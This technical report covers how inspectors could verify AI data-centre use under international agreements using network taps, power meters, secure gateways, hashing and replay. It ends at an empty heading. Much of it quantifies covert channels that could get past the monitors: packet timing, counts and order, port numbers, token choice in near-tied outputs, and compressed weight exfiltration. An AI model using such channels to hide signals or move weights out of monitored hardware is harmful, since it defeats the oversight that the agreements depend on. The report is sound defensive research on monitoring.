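# Side-channel leakage in AI verification hardware and what monitors can learn about compute

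## What a verification device sees and how information gets past it

AI verification means checking whether a company or a state uses its AI computers as it has promised. Researchers study it mainly for agreements between rival governments, since a government that gives up some use of AI will want evidence that its rivals have done the same. Much of the proposed evidence would come from devices that copy network traffic, meter electricity or log what a chip computes. Side-channel leakage is the escape of information through effects that weren't designed to carry it, such as the timing of data packets, the current in a power line or the heat of a processor. This leakage can reveal forbidden work to a monitor, but it can also carry the results of that work past a monitoring device.

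Suppose two governments agree that large data centres may serve only AI models that have passed certain safety tests. A company runs one of these data centres, with 100,000 AI chips, and declares that all of them answer customers' requests with approved models. This company is the operator, which technical papers usually call the prover. The verifier, perhaps an inspectorate that answers to the other government, checks the declaration. It does not take the operator's logs on trust, because the same chips can serve an approved model or train a new one, and a few thousand of them could do undeclared work while the rest serve customers.

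*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND and others, breaks the verifier's task into four questions. They are whether the declared models and outputs came from the computation that the operator claims, whether the models have the required properties, whether the declarations account for all the use of known data centres, and whether anyone has a hidden data centre. No device inside a known building can settle the last question. Side channels matter most to the third, which concerns the completeness of the operator's declarations.

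The same paper sets out six "layers" of verification. The three technical layers are security features built into AI chips, taps on the network, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think that any one layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would compensate for one another's weaknesses. They also expect operators to be able to get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The human layers could start sooner, but their strength depends on how many accomplices a cheating operator needs and how loyal they are.

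### The devices and where they sit

A network tap copies or intercepts the traffic on a data link. The obvious place for one is on the few fibre links that connect the building to the outside world, called north-south links. A tap there captures customers' requests, the models' answers, administrators' logins and diagnostic reports. Anyone using the chips in secret has to send instructions in and get results out, so a perfect tap on every outside link would need no other device.

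Tapping a data centre's network is also cheap. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya from April 2026, estimates that 256 Nvidia H100 chips answering requests at full capacity send out about 0.77 gigabits per second, which an inexpensive network card can handle. Even with a hundred times that traffic, the tap hardware for a 200,000-chip site would cost about 0.01% as much as the site. Cankaya calculated these numbers from published throughput figures, without measurements of the traffic entering or leaving an AI data centre, and describes the traffic estimate as a minimum.

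Taps can also sit on the links inside the building, called east-west links. On the links to storage, a tap shows which models the servers load, which datasets they read and when they save a partly trained model. On the links between servers, it captures the intermediate numbers that chips exchange when they share one large computation, and these identify the computation very precisely. The volume of this traffic is enormous, so Cankaya expects a verifier to capture only random samples of it, at roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's cost.

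The inside taps have a growing blind spot. Over short distances chips communicate through copper, which, unlike optical fibre, does not allow a simple passive splitter. Work that stays within one copper-connected rack never crosses an optical tap. Cankaya judges that Nvidia's planned NVL576 rack could by itself train what counted as a frontier model in early 2026. Verification therefore has to rely much more on the outside links and the storage links.

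A power meter records electricity use over time but captures none of the data. According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier could check such readings for declared work that runs slower than it should, chips that draw more power than the declared work needs, or a detailed pattern that does not fit that work. The method suits existing buildings because the chips need no modification. But it is imprecise, and Baker and colleagues recommend sensors and taps for cases where a small undeclared fraction matters little. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation, and found no published study of how often power-based detection of training raises a false alarm.

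The remaining option is a mechanism on the chip or directly beside it. With secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software, the chip could sign certificates identifying which code and data produced a given result. No other option gives as direct a view of the computation. However, the verifier must trust a chip that is in the operator's hands and may come from suppliers the verifier distrusts, and Baker and colleagues report several cases in which individual researchers on low budgets defeated the hardware security of leading companies. Designs that sit beside the chip try to avoid this problem. Ansari describes one in which a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure monitors all instructions and data that pass to and from the AI chip. How much this would reduce performance is not yet known.

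### Hashes, commitments and replay

A tap that sent the verifier a full copy of the traffic would expose customers' conversations and the operator's trade secrets, so the proposed designs send hashes instead. A hash is a short string computed from data of any length. Changing a single bit of the data changes the hash, and in practice nobody can construct different data with the same hash.

Once the verifier holds the hash, the operator is committed to the original data, which it can keep private but cannot later replace with something more innocent. The operator stores the originals. Later, the verifier picks hashes and asks the operator to produce the matching data inside a secured facility that gives the verifier only the result of the check. In a process called replay, separate machines in the facility run the declared model on the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded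 output.

Replaying everything would take a second data centre, but random checks can still be effective. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false, then $k$ random challenges hit at least one false record with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the example of 3,200 challenges, which detect misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% probability, regardless of total traffic. This strongly deters a covert adversary, meaning an operator that will cheat only where it expects to escape detection.

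The formula assumes that replaying a false record reveals that it is false. But a true record can also carry a hidden message. AI chips do not always round numbers the same way, so replay usually has to tolerate small differences between the recorded output and the repeated one. An operator could encode the message by choosing among the tolerated outputs.

### Side channels, covert channels and steganography

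The terms "side channel", "covert channel" and "steganography" overlap in the literature, so they are defined here. A side channel is a physical or timing effect that carries information outside a system's intended outputs. A server's power draw is a side channel because it rises and falls with the work on the chips. A covert channel is an unintended path that somebody deliberately uses to send information. For example, the operator's software could vary the gaps between packets to encode a message for a partner outside. Steganography hides a message inside data that looks ordinary. Cankaya and colleagues cite a demonstration that used padding bytes, the filler that brings a network packet up to its minimum length.

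The right remedy depends on this distinction. A tap that receives each packet and sends out a fresh copy on a fixed schedule removes most of the information that the gaps between packets could carry, along with any signal in the physical properties of the light. But it would also copy a message hidden in the padding unless it overwrote the padding. Hashing alone stops neither kind of leak, because the gaps are not part of the hashed data and a message hidden inside the data still gets a valid hash. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a secure gateway device, a tap at the data centre's edge that cleans and re-times traffic as well as hashing it.

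### Three directions of leakage

Information can get past the device from the cluster to the outside world, the operator's secrets can leak to the verifier, and information from the chips can reach a sensor that the verifier reads. The same physical effect may carry all three flows, but their consequences are very different.

Leakage to the outside world undermines completeness. The verifier in the example wants to argue that approved models answering customers account for everything that left the building, so the chips did no undeclared work that was useful to the operator. A leak breaks this argument because the outside tap is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving, not to stop the work from running. The verifier can also do little about the instructions coming in, since customers' prompts are free text and an operator can hide almost anything in them.

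Cankaya and colleagues think that blocking every bit is probably futile, so the verifier's conclusion depends on what an operator could do with a slow leak. Cankaya roughly guesses that the covert rate with a well-constrained outside tap would be around 100 bits per second. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 2,500 years, but leaking a page of text with the main findings of a secret experiment would take about four minutes. The guess needs testing against real traffic, and Cankaya calls the rate the most important unknown in judging whether outside taps are enough on their own.

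Leakage to the verifier limits the access an operator will grant, and an operator that cannot bound it has good reason to refuse the device. Baker and colleagues warn that taps and sensors could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Even if a tap sends only hashes, a compromised one could signal through their order or timing. An uncompromised tap is still open to a dictionary attack, in which the verifier hashes many likely messages and looks for matches. Cankaya's main defence is a passive optical splitter on the line to the verifier that lets the operator inspect and recompute every outgoing hash. Sending the hashes at regular intervals in a fixed order counters signalling, and cutting the data into pieces that are hard to guess makes dictionary attacks harder.

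Leakage to a sensor can help the verifier, because chips cannot compute without drawing power and giving off heat, whatever the operator declares. If the declared work explains only 80% of the electricity that the chips used, the operator has to account for the other 20%. The evidence is indirect, and an operator that controls the software can try to make hidden work resemble declared work. A power reading detailed enough to distinguish one computation from another may also compromise confidentiality by revealing something about the operator's models.

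### How mature the devices are

The components are much more developed than the systems that would combine them. Taps that timestamp traffic at full line speed are in commercial use, and the German stock exchange has disclosed that it runs dozens of them. Cankaya regards finance as a close precedent, because traders have reasons to hide their behaviour and regulators demand complete records. AI verification is harder because the parties distrust each other. Engineers have built devices that remove hidden messages from network traffic, but they designed them for settings where one party controls and trusts the device.

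The secure gateway device, which is meant to solve that problem, exists as a design and a software simulation. The Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link, which is common at a data centre's edge. Cankaya and colleagues point to faster systems that do similar work, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They also say the design still needs empirical validation.

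Ansari rates verification mechanisms by readiness. Coarse power monitoring of a whole facility can be deployed now, and identifying AI work by combining power with other signals is a near-term prospect. Trustworthy on-chip metering still needs research. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they were intended for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that developing trustworthy metering would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

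Confidential Computing isolates code and data in protected areas of a processor called trusted execution environments. It has reached the pilot stage, with the UK AI Security Institute using it to run confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions.

Cryptography may eventually replace some replay. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a working prototype that proves a specific model generated a specific reply. In its developers' tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, it needed about 72 times the GPU effort of ordinary serving, or 94 times at the heaviest load. With that overhead, an operator could prove a sample of its replies but hardly all of them. A proof about one reply also doesn't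 show what else the chips were doing.

No regime that Ansari reviewed uses verification devices. The EU's AI Act, the 2023 US executive order (since revoked) and the UK's voluntary arrangements all rely on companies' self-reported computing figures, without an independent technical check. International proposals are still concepts or in early negotiation.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American technology companies signed in September 2026, does not change this. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the accord says only what controls and audits each company "should" implement and has no legal force. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports later commitments that set deadlines for hiring external auditors and establishing internal controls. Neither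 account mentions monitoring hardware.

The closest American legislation is the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location tracking for exported advanced chips. When Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* described the bill in 2026, it had not yet become law, but a House committee had passed it and the Senate's annual defence bill contained a companion version. A verifier could use a location signal to learn where a chip is, but not what it is computing.

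## Deciding how much leakage each claim can tolerate

Whether Cankaya's guess of 100 bits per second is low enough depends on what an operator would have to send to break its promise. A verifier therefore has to work out a tolerated leak rate for each claim, which is the highest total rate of covert communication at which the claim still holds.

Transfer time is size in bits divided by rate, or $t = S/R$. The times in the table below are calculated this way for four things an operator might want to move. Weights are the numbers a model has learned. Gradients are the corrections to those weights that copies of a model exchange while they train together. A token is a word or part of a word, and takes about 17 bits to send without compression.

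| What has to cross | Size in bits | 10 b/s | 1 kb/s | 5 kb/s | 40 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, 8 bits each | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 1,800 years | 18 years | 3.5 years | 3.9 hours |
| One gradient exchange for that model, 16 bits each | 1.1 × 10¹² | 3,500 years | 35 years | 7.1 years | 7.8 hours |
| A 1 TB model | 8 × 10¹² | 25,000 years | 250 years | 51 years | 2.3 days |
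| A 1,000-token answer | 17,000 | 28 minutes | 17 seconds | 3.4 seconds | 0.4 milliseconds |

The 40 Mb/s column uses the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues calculate for messages hidden in the answers of a 200,000-chip cluster. The 5 kb/s column uses an example rate from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk.

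If a claim has to hold for a time $T$, the tolerated rate is $R = S/T$. To keep the 70-billion-parameter model inside the building for five years, the total leakage rate must stay below about 3.5 kb/s. This assumes that the operator sends the weights without compressing them. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model to 1.15 bits per weight with little loss of accuracy after some retraining. If the larger model compressed equally well, the tolerated rate would fall to about 510 b/s, and a 5 kb/s leak would carry the weights out in about six months.

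### What a limit of a few kilobits per second rules out

MIRI argues for tolerating single-digit kilobits per second of leakage because defences are much cheaper if they don't have to stop every bit. Based on a three-week survey, its author expects that a guarded facility could reach that level for less than 1% of the monitored cluster's cost. The argument assumes a covert adversary.

The limit works very well against synchronous training, in which copies of a model exchange gradients after every step. At 5 kb/s, a single exchange for the 70-billion-parameter model would take seven years, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges.

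MIRI also considers such rates borderline useless for covert distributed inference (inference is running a finished model to produce answers). This seems right if the model is split across the monitored boundary, because the two halves would have to exchange thousands of intermediate values for every token. If there are 5,000 values of 16 bits each, sending them for one token takes 16 seconds at 5 kb/s.

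It does not hold for a hidden model that fits entirely inside the boundary, because only the text has to leave. At 5 kb/s, about 25,000 answers of 1,000 tokens could leave each day uncompressed. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict the text of real chatbot conversations, which let them compress it to about 9% of its size at 17 bits a token. When a model first rewrote its mathematical solutions tersely, the figure fell below 4%. An answer compressed that far would take about a minute to send even at 10 b/s. But prediction-based compression requires both sides to run the same model with exactly the same arithmetic, since a small numerical difference can ruin the decoding.

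A kilobit limit protects large weights for a while and prevents synchronous training across the boundary, but short, valuable results from hidden work done inside can still get out.

MIRI would add regular memory wipes, which help against undeclared models brought in from outside. If an operator had to smuggle in the 70-billion-parameter model again every week, it would need a data rate of about 930 kb/s. The wipes work only if the operator can't hide the model in customers' prompts, a route that Cankaya and colleagues do not restrict.

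### Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests restricting the ordinary connections inside a data centre by dividing the chips into pods of about 128. Chips within a pod would communicate at more than 400 Gb/s, but each pod's connection to anything outside it would be limited to about 1 Mb/s in each direction. Inspectors and cameras could check the networking equipment, so the verifier would not need to see the operator's code, data or models.

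The proposal relies on the difference in size between gradients and text. Its example is Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained mostly in groups of 128 H100 chips.

1. In ordinary training, each pod sends and receives a full set of 16-bit gradients every 6.2 seconds. This takes about 1 Tb/s in each direction.
2. A pod that only answers requests needs at most about 680 kb/s for its tokens, roughly 1.5 million times less.
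3. The operator might use a training method that communicates less. The proposal assumes exchanges that are 100 times smaller and 100 times rarer, which brings training down to about 105 Mb/s.
4. A limit of 1 Mb/s leaves enough room for inference and still makes this economical form of training about 100 times slower.

An operator could instead use pipeline parallelism, giving each pod a few layers of one very deep model and passing the intermediate values from pod to pod. The same limit would then allow 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, compared with the 2.6 million tokens per second processed in Llama's training. The proposal presents these figures as illustrations and calls the adjustment for efficient training methods a large source of error.

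Loading the model at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days, so the proposal would open a fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. The limit doesn't apply while that connection is open, so the verifier needs another way to check what passes through it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, suggest sending the weights through a server the verifier trusts, which would confirm that the model is approved.

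Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested bandwidth limits on real hardware, with four Nvidia A100 chips in two servers. Training runs averaged 8 to 24 Gb/s between the servers, while text inference sent about 80 kb/s. Image generation reached about 5.6 Mb/s in bursts, which would exceed a 1 Mb/s limit. They settled on a limit of 8 Mb/s, and all the inference tests stayed within it once the model had loaded.

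Their test has clear limits as evidence. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, where the operator could falsify its readings, and sampled only every 15 seconds. The models were small enough to fit on one or two chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also leave open whether the method would catch reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, or LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of the weights.

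Another reason to keep these limits separate from the leak rates above is that a limiter counts bits regardless of their content, so the operator can fill the permitted bandwidth with anything. At 1 Mb/s, the 70-billion-parameter model's weights could leave the pod in six and a half days. A limit of this size can therefore support a claim that no large training run spans several pods, but not a claim that a model stayed in its pod.

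### Training methods that communicate rarely

The margin between training and inference has been shrinking because researchers want to train models over ordinary internet connections. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and then the groups average their changes.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried a basic version with 500 steps between exchanges. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still produced a burst of more than 1 Gb/s, which their alarm easily detected.

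More efficient versions already exist at a much larger scale. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, on groups of at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Each group exchanged its changes only every 30 steps and sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. The model scored about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text.

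This is 0.22 bits per parameter, or about 2 GB per exchange. Average traffic is about 2,200 times lower than it would be if full 16-bit gradients were sent at every step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes a 10,000-fold saving, which is therefore cautious, but not by a wide margin.

The run took at least 110,000 steps, so each group needed about 3,600 exchanges. Uploading them alone would take roughly 360 years at 5 kb/s, 1.8 years at 1 Mb/s and 16 days at 40 Mb/s. To make the uploads take at least ten years, a verifier would have to limit each group to about 180 kb/s. A limit of a few kilobits per second is far below that and still prevents this kind of training, whereas 1 Mb/s would only delay it.

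Raising the bandwidth limit to suit faster inference narrows the gap between the limit and what training needs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-chip unit serving DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, may need about 11 Mb/s for honest traffic. If the compression from Covenant-72B worked on that model, training with 10-second steps would need about 490 Mb/s, only about 40 times as much.

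Other work in 2026 points the same way, though none of it comes near kilobit rates:

- *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports simulations that needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than ordinary training, and a real run of a 12-billion-parameter model on chips in separate locations.
- *SPICE* (2026) describes a method that trained at nearly the same speed when the connection slowed from 10 Gb/s to 1 Gb/s. The models had at most 551 million parameters, and all eight chips sat in one machine with artificially limited connections.
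- *Agora* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose layers were spread across computers on the internet. No participant had to hold the whole model.
- *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Well-connected groups hold full copies, and weaker participants share one by exchanging compressed intermediate values.

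The last two methods matter for small monitored units because they make it less safe for a verifier to assume that a unit too small to hold a model could not help to train it.

### Rack, pod or building

A leak limit restricts only what crosses a boundary, so the operator can do whatever it likes inside. The verifier therefore has to ask how much a unit could achieve if nothing crossed its boundary.

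Treaty proposals give some idea of how much computation would be too much. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four set thresholds, prohibiting training runs above totals that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The strictest would also require licensing or monitoring for runs of at least 10²² operations and for anyone with computing power equal to 16 H100 chips.

The next table shows how long an isolated unit would need to reach these totals. These figures are also calculated, and assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, about 40% of its peak.

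| Isolated unit | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server, 8 H100s | 36 days | 10 years | 99 years | 9,900 years |
| One pod, 128 H100s | 2.3 days | 7 months | 6 years | 620 years |
| One building, 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A perfect seal around the whole building could keep a prohibited model inside, but it would not prevent the training run that produced it. With perimeters around pods of 128 chips, a limit on communication prevents runs of 10²⁵ operations or more from finishing within a few years, but a patient operator could still exceed 10²⁴ operations.

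New hardware makes each unit more powerful. MIRI draws its example perimeter around eight racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or 576 chips. Even if these were no faster than H100s, one unit would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 50 days. Small perimeters also do little against hidden inference because, according to MIRI, a single modern rack has enough memory for two copies of the largest current models.

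Smaller units also cost more, since each needs its own enclosure and monitored links, and they can obstruct honest work. Operators often use one group of chips to process prompts and another to generate answers, and the two groups exchange a lot of intermediate data. MIRI suggests that each unit contain chips from both groups, so that this traffic never reaches the unit's boundary.

The tolerable rate also depends on the number of units. If a 100,000-chip building has 174 units of 576 chips and each leaks 5 kb/s to the outside, the total is 870 kb/s. If each unit sent a different part of the 70-billion-parameter model, the whole model would leak in about a week. For claims about weights, the verifier therefore has to add up the leaks from all the units. Training across units depends more on the rate per unit, because every unit that trains its own copy has to receive the full update.

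Baker and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by limiting verification to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Work on that scale must span many 128-chip pods. A secret experiment on one pod would fall outside their scope, whatever the leak rate.

### Whether a few bits can matter

The value of a computation depends little on the length of its answer. If hidden chips test 1,024 designs for a new model and report only which one worked best, the report is 10 bits long and takes one second to send at 10 b/s. It could save a laboratory outside the building months of work.

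Rinberg and colleagues tested how much a strong model can convey in ten bits. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, attempted a problem, asked the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and used the answers to revise it. Among problems that Haiku had first failed and a larger Claude model could solve, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

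However, Haiku did nearly as well on most of the benchmarks in a control experiment where it answered its own questions, so most of this improvement did not come from Opus. On grade-school mathematics, Haiku corrected 19% of its failures alone and 23% with Opus's help. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the figures were 6.5% and 7.9%. Opus had also seen the correct solutions before it answered. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains.

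The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ten bits can transfer a large model's abilities in general. That limitation doesn't weaken the example of the 1,024 designs, where the receiver already has every candidate and only needs to know which one to choose. An operator with a capable research team outside the building would often be in that position.

MIRI's case for a few kilobits per second is convincing for synchronous training, and for weights if the verifier allows for compression and adds up the leaks, but much less so for the claim that no useful undeclared work took place. Cankaya and colleagues see this combination of hidden computation and very small signals as the main remaining risk, and they do not expect a gateway to remove it. They would add checks on what the chips were doing, such as tapping the links inside the building and comparing declared work with the cluster's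 total capacity.

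## Closing timing, traffic and output channels on a monitored link

The few kilobits per second that MIRI would tolerate must cover everything an operator could vary in its outgoing traffic: packet headers, timing, order, and the text itself. The secure gateway device of Cankaya and colleagues rewrites the headers and controls the timing and order, but it leaves the text, by far the largest remaining channel, unchanged.

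### One packet's path through the gateway

When a chip produces a token of an answer to a customer, the server puts the token into a packet, with a header containing addresses, port numbers and sequence numbers, and sends it towards the edge of the data centre. The gateway sits just inside the point where the operator encrypts traffic for the internet, so it receives readable text. If the operator also encrypts its internal links, the gateway hashes the encrypted text and the operator keeps the keys for later checks. Cankaya and colleagues expect a large site to have many gateways, perhaps one for each group of several thousand chips.

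The gateway first cleans the header. It sets padding bits to zero, but it can't do that with every field, because some have to be unpredictable. Each connection that uses TCP, the internet's main transport protocol, starts from a random sequence number, because an attacker who could guess the number could insert false data. A server that opens a connection also picks a port number, typically from 28,232 options, so each choice can encode $\log_2 28{,}232 \approx 15$ bits. At 1,000 new connections per second, port numbers alone could leak about 15 kb/s.

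The gateway therefore overwrites these fields with random values, and neither party may control the values, since whoever did could use them to send messages. The two sides generate them with a coin-flip protocol:

1. The operator's device and the verifier's device each choose a number and send the other a hash of it.
2. Once the hashes have committed both sides, they reveal the numbers.
3. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing a 1 wherever the two differ. The result is random as long as at least one side chose randomly.

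A side that disliked the result could refuse to reveal its number, so an agreement would have to count refusals as failures. The devices prepare the values in bulk and the gateway uses them in a fixed order, which avoids delay and lets both sides check that it used the right ones. The gateway must also store each substitution so that replies reach the right place, which takes about 200 bytes per TCP connection. It must then adjust the sequence number of every later packet. Cankaya and colleagues cite an earlier device, built from a programmable network switch, that tracked 200,000 connections at once.

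Next, the gateway holds the packet in a buffer, for example for 10 milliseconds, and sends it out on a fixed schedule. It also hashes the contents, leaving out the header because it has changed. One hash can cover a single packet or a long series of them. Longer series mean fewer hashes to store, but the operator has to replay more work whenever the verifier challenges a hash.

Only the hashes go to the verifier, over a separate fibre. They first pass through a second re-timing stage, which the operator controls, so that their timing can't carry a signal.

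### How each side checks the other's processor

The gateway contains several processors, and the two governments are unlikely to agree on who should build them. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya notes that arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and failed. Researchers have also demonstrated sabotaged chips that differ from normal ones only in the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to find with an electron microscope.

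The gateway design avoids the problem by using passive optical splitters to make each processor's inputs and outputs visible to the side that distrusts it. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused so that some light passes from one into the other. It has no transistors or software, and an inspector can examine the glass.

The processor that computes the hashes belongs to the verifier, so the operator has a splitter on the processor's output and recomputes every hash. The verifier's equipment can likewise check the operator's re-timing stage through a splitter on that stage's output. Both sides can also compare the cleaned traffic with the agreed rules and random values.

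Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, make some of these links one-way. An isolator on the operator's copy of the hash line lets the operator read the hashes but not send light back to interfere with them. An isolator on the main hash line would stop the verifier from sending commands into the data centre. A one-way link doesn't limit what travels in the permitted direction, so the operator still needs to check the hashes.

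Splitting also weakens the main signal, by about 0.5 decibels if the splitter diverts 10% of the light to the copy. Cankaya calculates that single-mode fibre, used over longer distances, can usually tolerate this. Multimode fibre, common inside groups of servers, can tolerate at most a 5% split, and only with direct cabling.

The more serious limitation is that an observer can detect only what its receiver measures. A sender could hide a message in the polarisation of the light, and a receiver that measures only brightness would miss it. Re-timing removes such signals by sending a fresh copy, but only if the side that fears the leak trusts the last laser on the line. The operator's re-timing stage provides that laser on the way to the verifier, and the verifier likewise needs to trust the last transmitter on the way to the outside world.

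### How much timing and packet counts can carry

Without re-timing, a sender can encode a bit in each packet by making the gap before it long or short. The standard maximum for an Ethernet packet is 1,518 bytes, and 8 more bytes go ahead of it to mark its start. On a link of 1 gigabit per second the capacity is therefore

$$\frac{10^9}{(1{,}518+8)\times 8} \approx 82{,}000 \text{ packets per second},$$

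or about 82 kb/s at one bit per packet. This matches the figure of 81,913 b/s that Cankaya quotes from earlier research. It isn't an absolute ceiling, because four distinguishable gaps would carry two bits per packet. Cankaya adds that faster, busier links leave less spare time between packets for such signals.

Re-timing removes the gaps, but the operator can still choose how many packets to send in each window. In a 10-millisecond window, a link of 100 gigabits per second carries up to 125 million bytes, or about 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. Choosing a number between zero and 625,000 encodes $\log_2 625{,}000 \approx 19$ bits. At 100 windows per second, the rate is about 1.9 kb/s.

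That would be within MIRI's limit if there were only one link. But Cankaya estimates that a 200,000-chip site has about 600 gigabits per second of traffic, which would fill six such links and allow nearly 12 kb/s of leakage in total. Longer windows greatly reduce leakage, since the number of bits per window grows slowly while the number of windows per second falls. With a window of 100 milliseconds, each link would leak about 230 b/s.

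### Packet order

The order of the packets can carry far more information than their number. A busy link mixes packets from many connections, and the operator controls all of these connections, so it can choose which one sends the next packet. With 1,000 connections, each choice encodes up to $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10$ bits. Over 625,000 packets, this is about 6 million bits per window, or more than 600 megabits per second. To read the message, a partner has to see the combined traffic on the link, which is easy if the operator runs the router just outside the gateway.

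Most research on timing channels considers a single connection, where an operator can't signal through the order of packets across connections or the number sent on each. Even Cankaya's account of the gateway has packets leave in their original order, which would leave this channel open. Cankaya and colleagues close it by giving every connection a fixed number of packets in each window and having the gateway set the order of the connections, so the operator can't choose either.

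They expect the remaining timing signals to come only from the opening and closing of connections. These signals could still be significant on a busy site. If 1,000 connections closed every second and the operator could choose which of ten time windows each one closed in, it could send about 3.3 kb/s.

A fixed packet count also requires the gateway to fill a slot when no token is ready. If it inserts a dummy packet that the recipient can recognise, the operator can signal at up to about 100 b/s per connection by holding a token back for one window. To prevent this, the gateway could keep a small reserve of tokens and release them at a steady rate, treating an empty reserve as a failure.

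### What the delay and padding cost

Language models typically take 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce a token, so a 10-millisecond buffer would be hard for a customer to notice. It delays every token by the same amount, so the delay doesn't build up. If the gateway re-times both directions, the buffers add about 20 milliseconds to each request and its answer. This delay is more noticeable for an AI agent that makes hundreds of short calls in sequence.

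The amount of padding depends on the window. If a model produces a token every 30 milliseconds and each connection gets one slot every 10 milliseconds, two out of three slots are empty, and the traffic triples to about 1.8 terabits per second for the 200,000-chip site. The inexpensive tap hardware that Cankaya priced would handle more than 30 times that volume. A 30-millisecond window would remove most of the padding but lengthen the delay.

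Storage costs more than the taps. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a 100,000-chip site would send out at most about 1,260 petabytes a year, if every token travelled in its own 200-byte message. The hard drives to store this would cost roughly €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a site. Reliability may matter more to the operator, because a failed gateway would cut off everything behind it, and they estimate that a single 256-chip unit brings in about $100,000 of revenue a day.

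### Why replay leaves room for messages in the output

A language model scores every possible next token and picks a token partly at random. A number called the seed determines all the random choices. Many systems use the seed to generate a small random bonus for each token, add it to the token's score and pick the token with the highest total. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore get the same answer.

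In practice the answers sometimes differ. Computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and the order in which a chip adds numbers depends on its model, its software and how many requests it is handling at once. These tiny differences can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found that over 98% of tokens match when both sides use the same seed, and that otherwise there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

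Small differences can still affect whole answers. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which researchers ran a large model 1,000 times on the same input, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different outputs. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeated runs on a graphics chip differed from the first run on the same input.

If the verifier accepts either token in a near tie, the operator can send one bit by choosing between them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculated how much information this could carry. They ran 500 real user prompts through four models of 3 to 30 billion parameters and counted the tokens that a verifier would accept at each position. If it accepts $n$ tokens at a position, the operator can send at most $\log_2 n$ bits there.

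For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four, the limit came to less than 0.5% of what an unchecked operator could send. An unchecked operator could choose any of about 152,000 tokens, which is about 17 bits, so less than 0.1 bits per token remain. Cankaya and colleagues apply this to a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second:

$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 40 \text{ million bits per second}.$$

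This is more than 3,000 times the capacity of the packet counts on six links.

### Checking the 40 megabits

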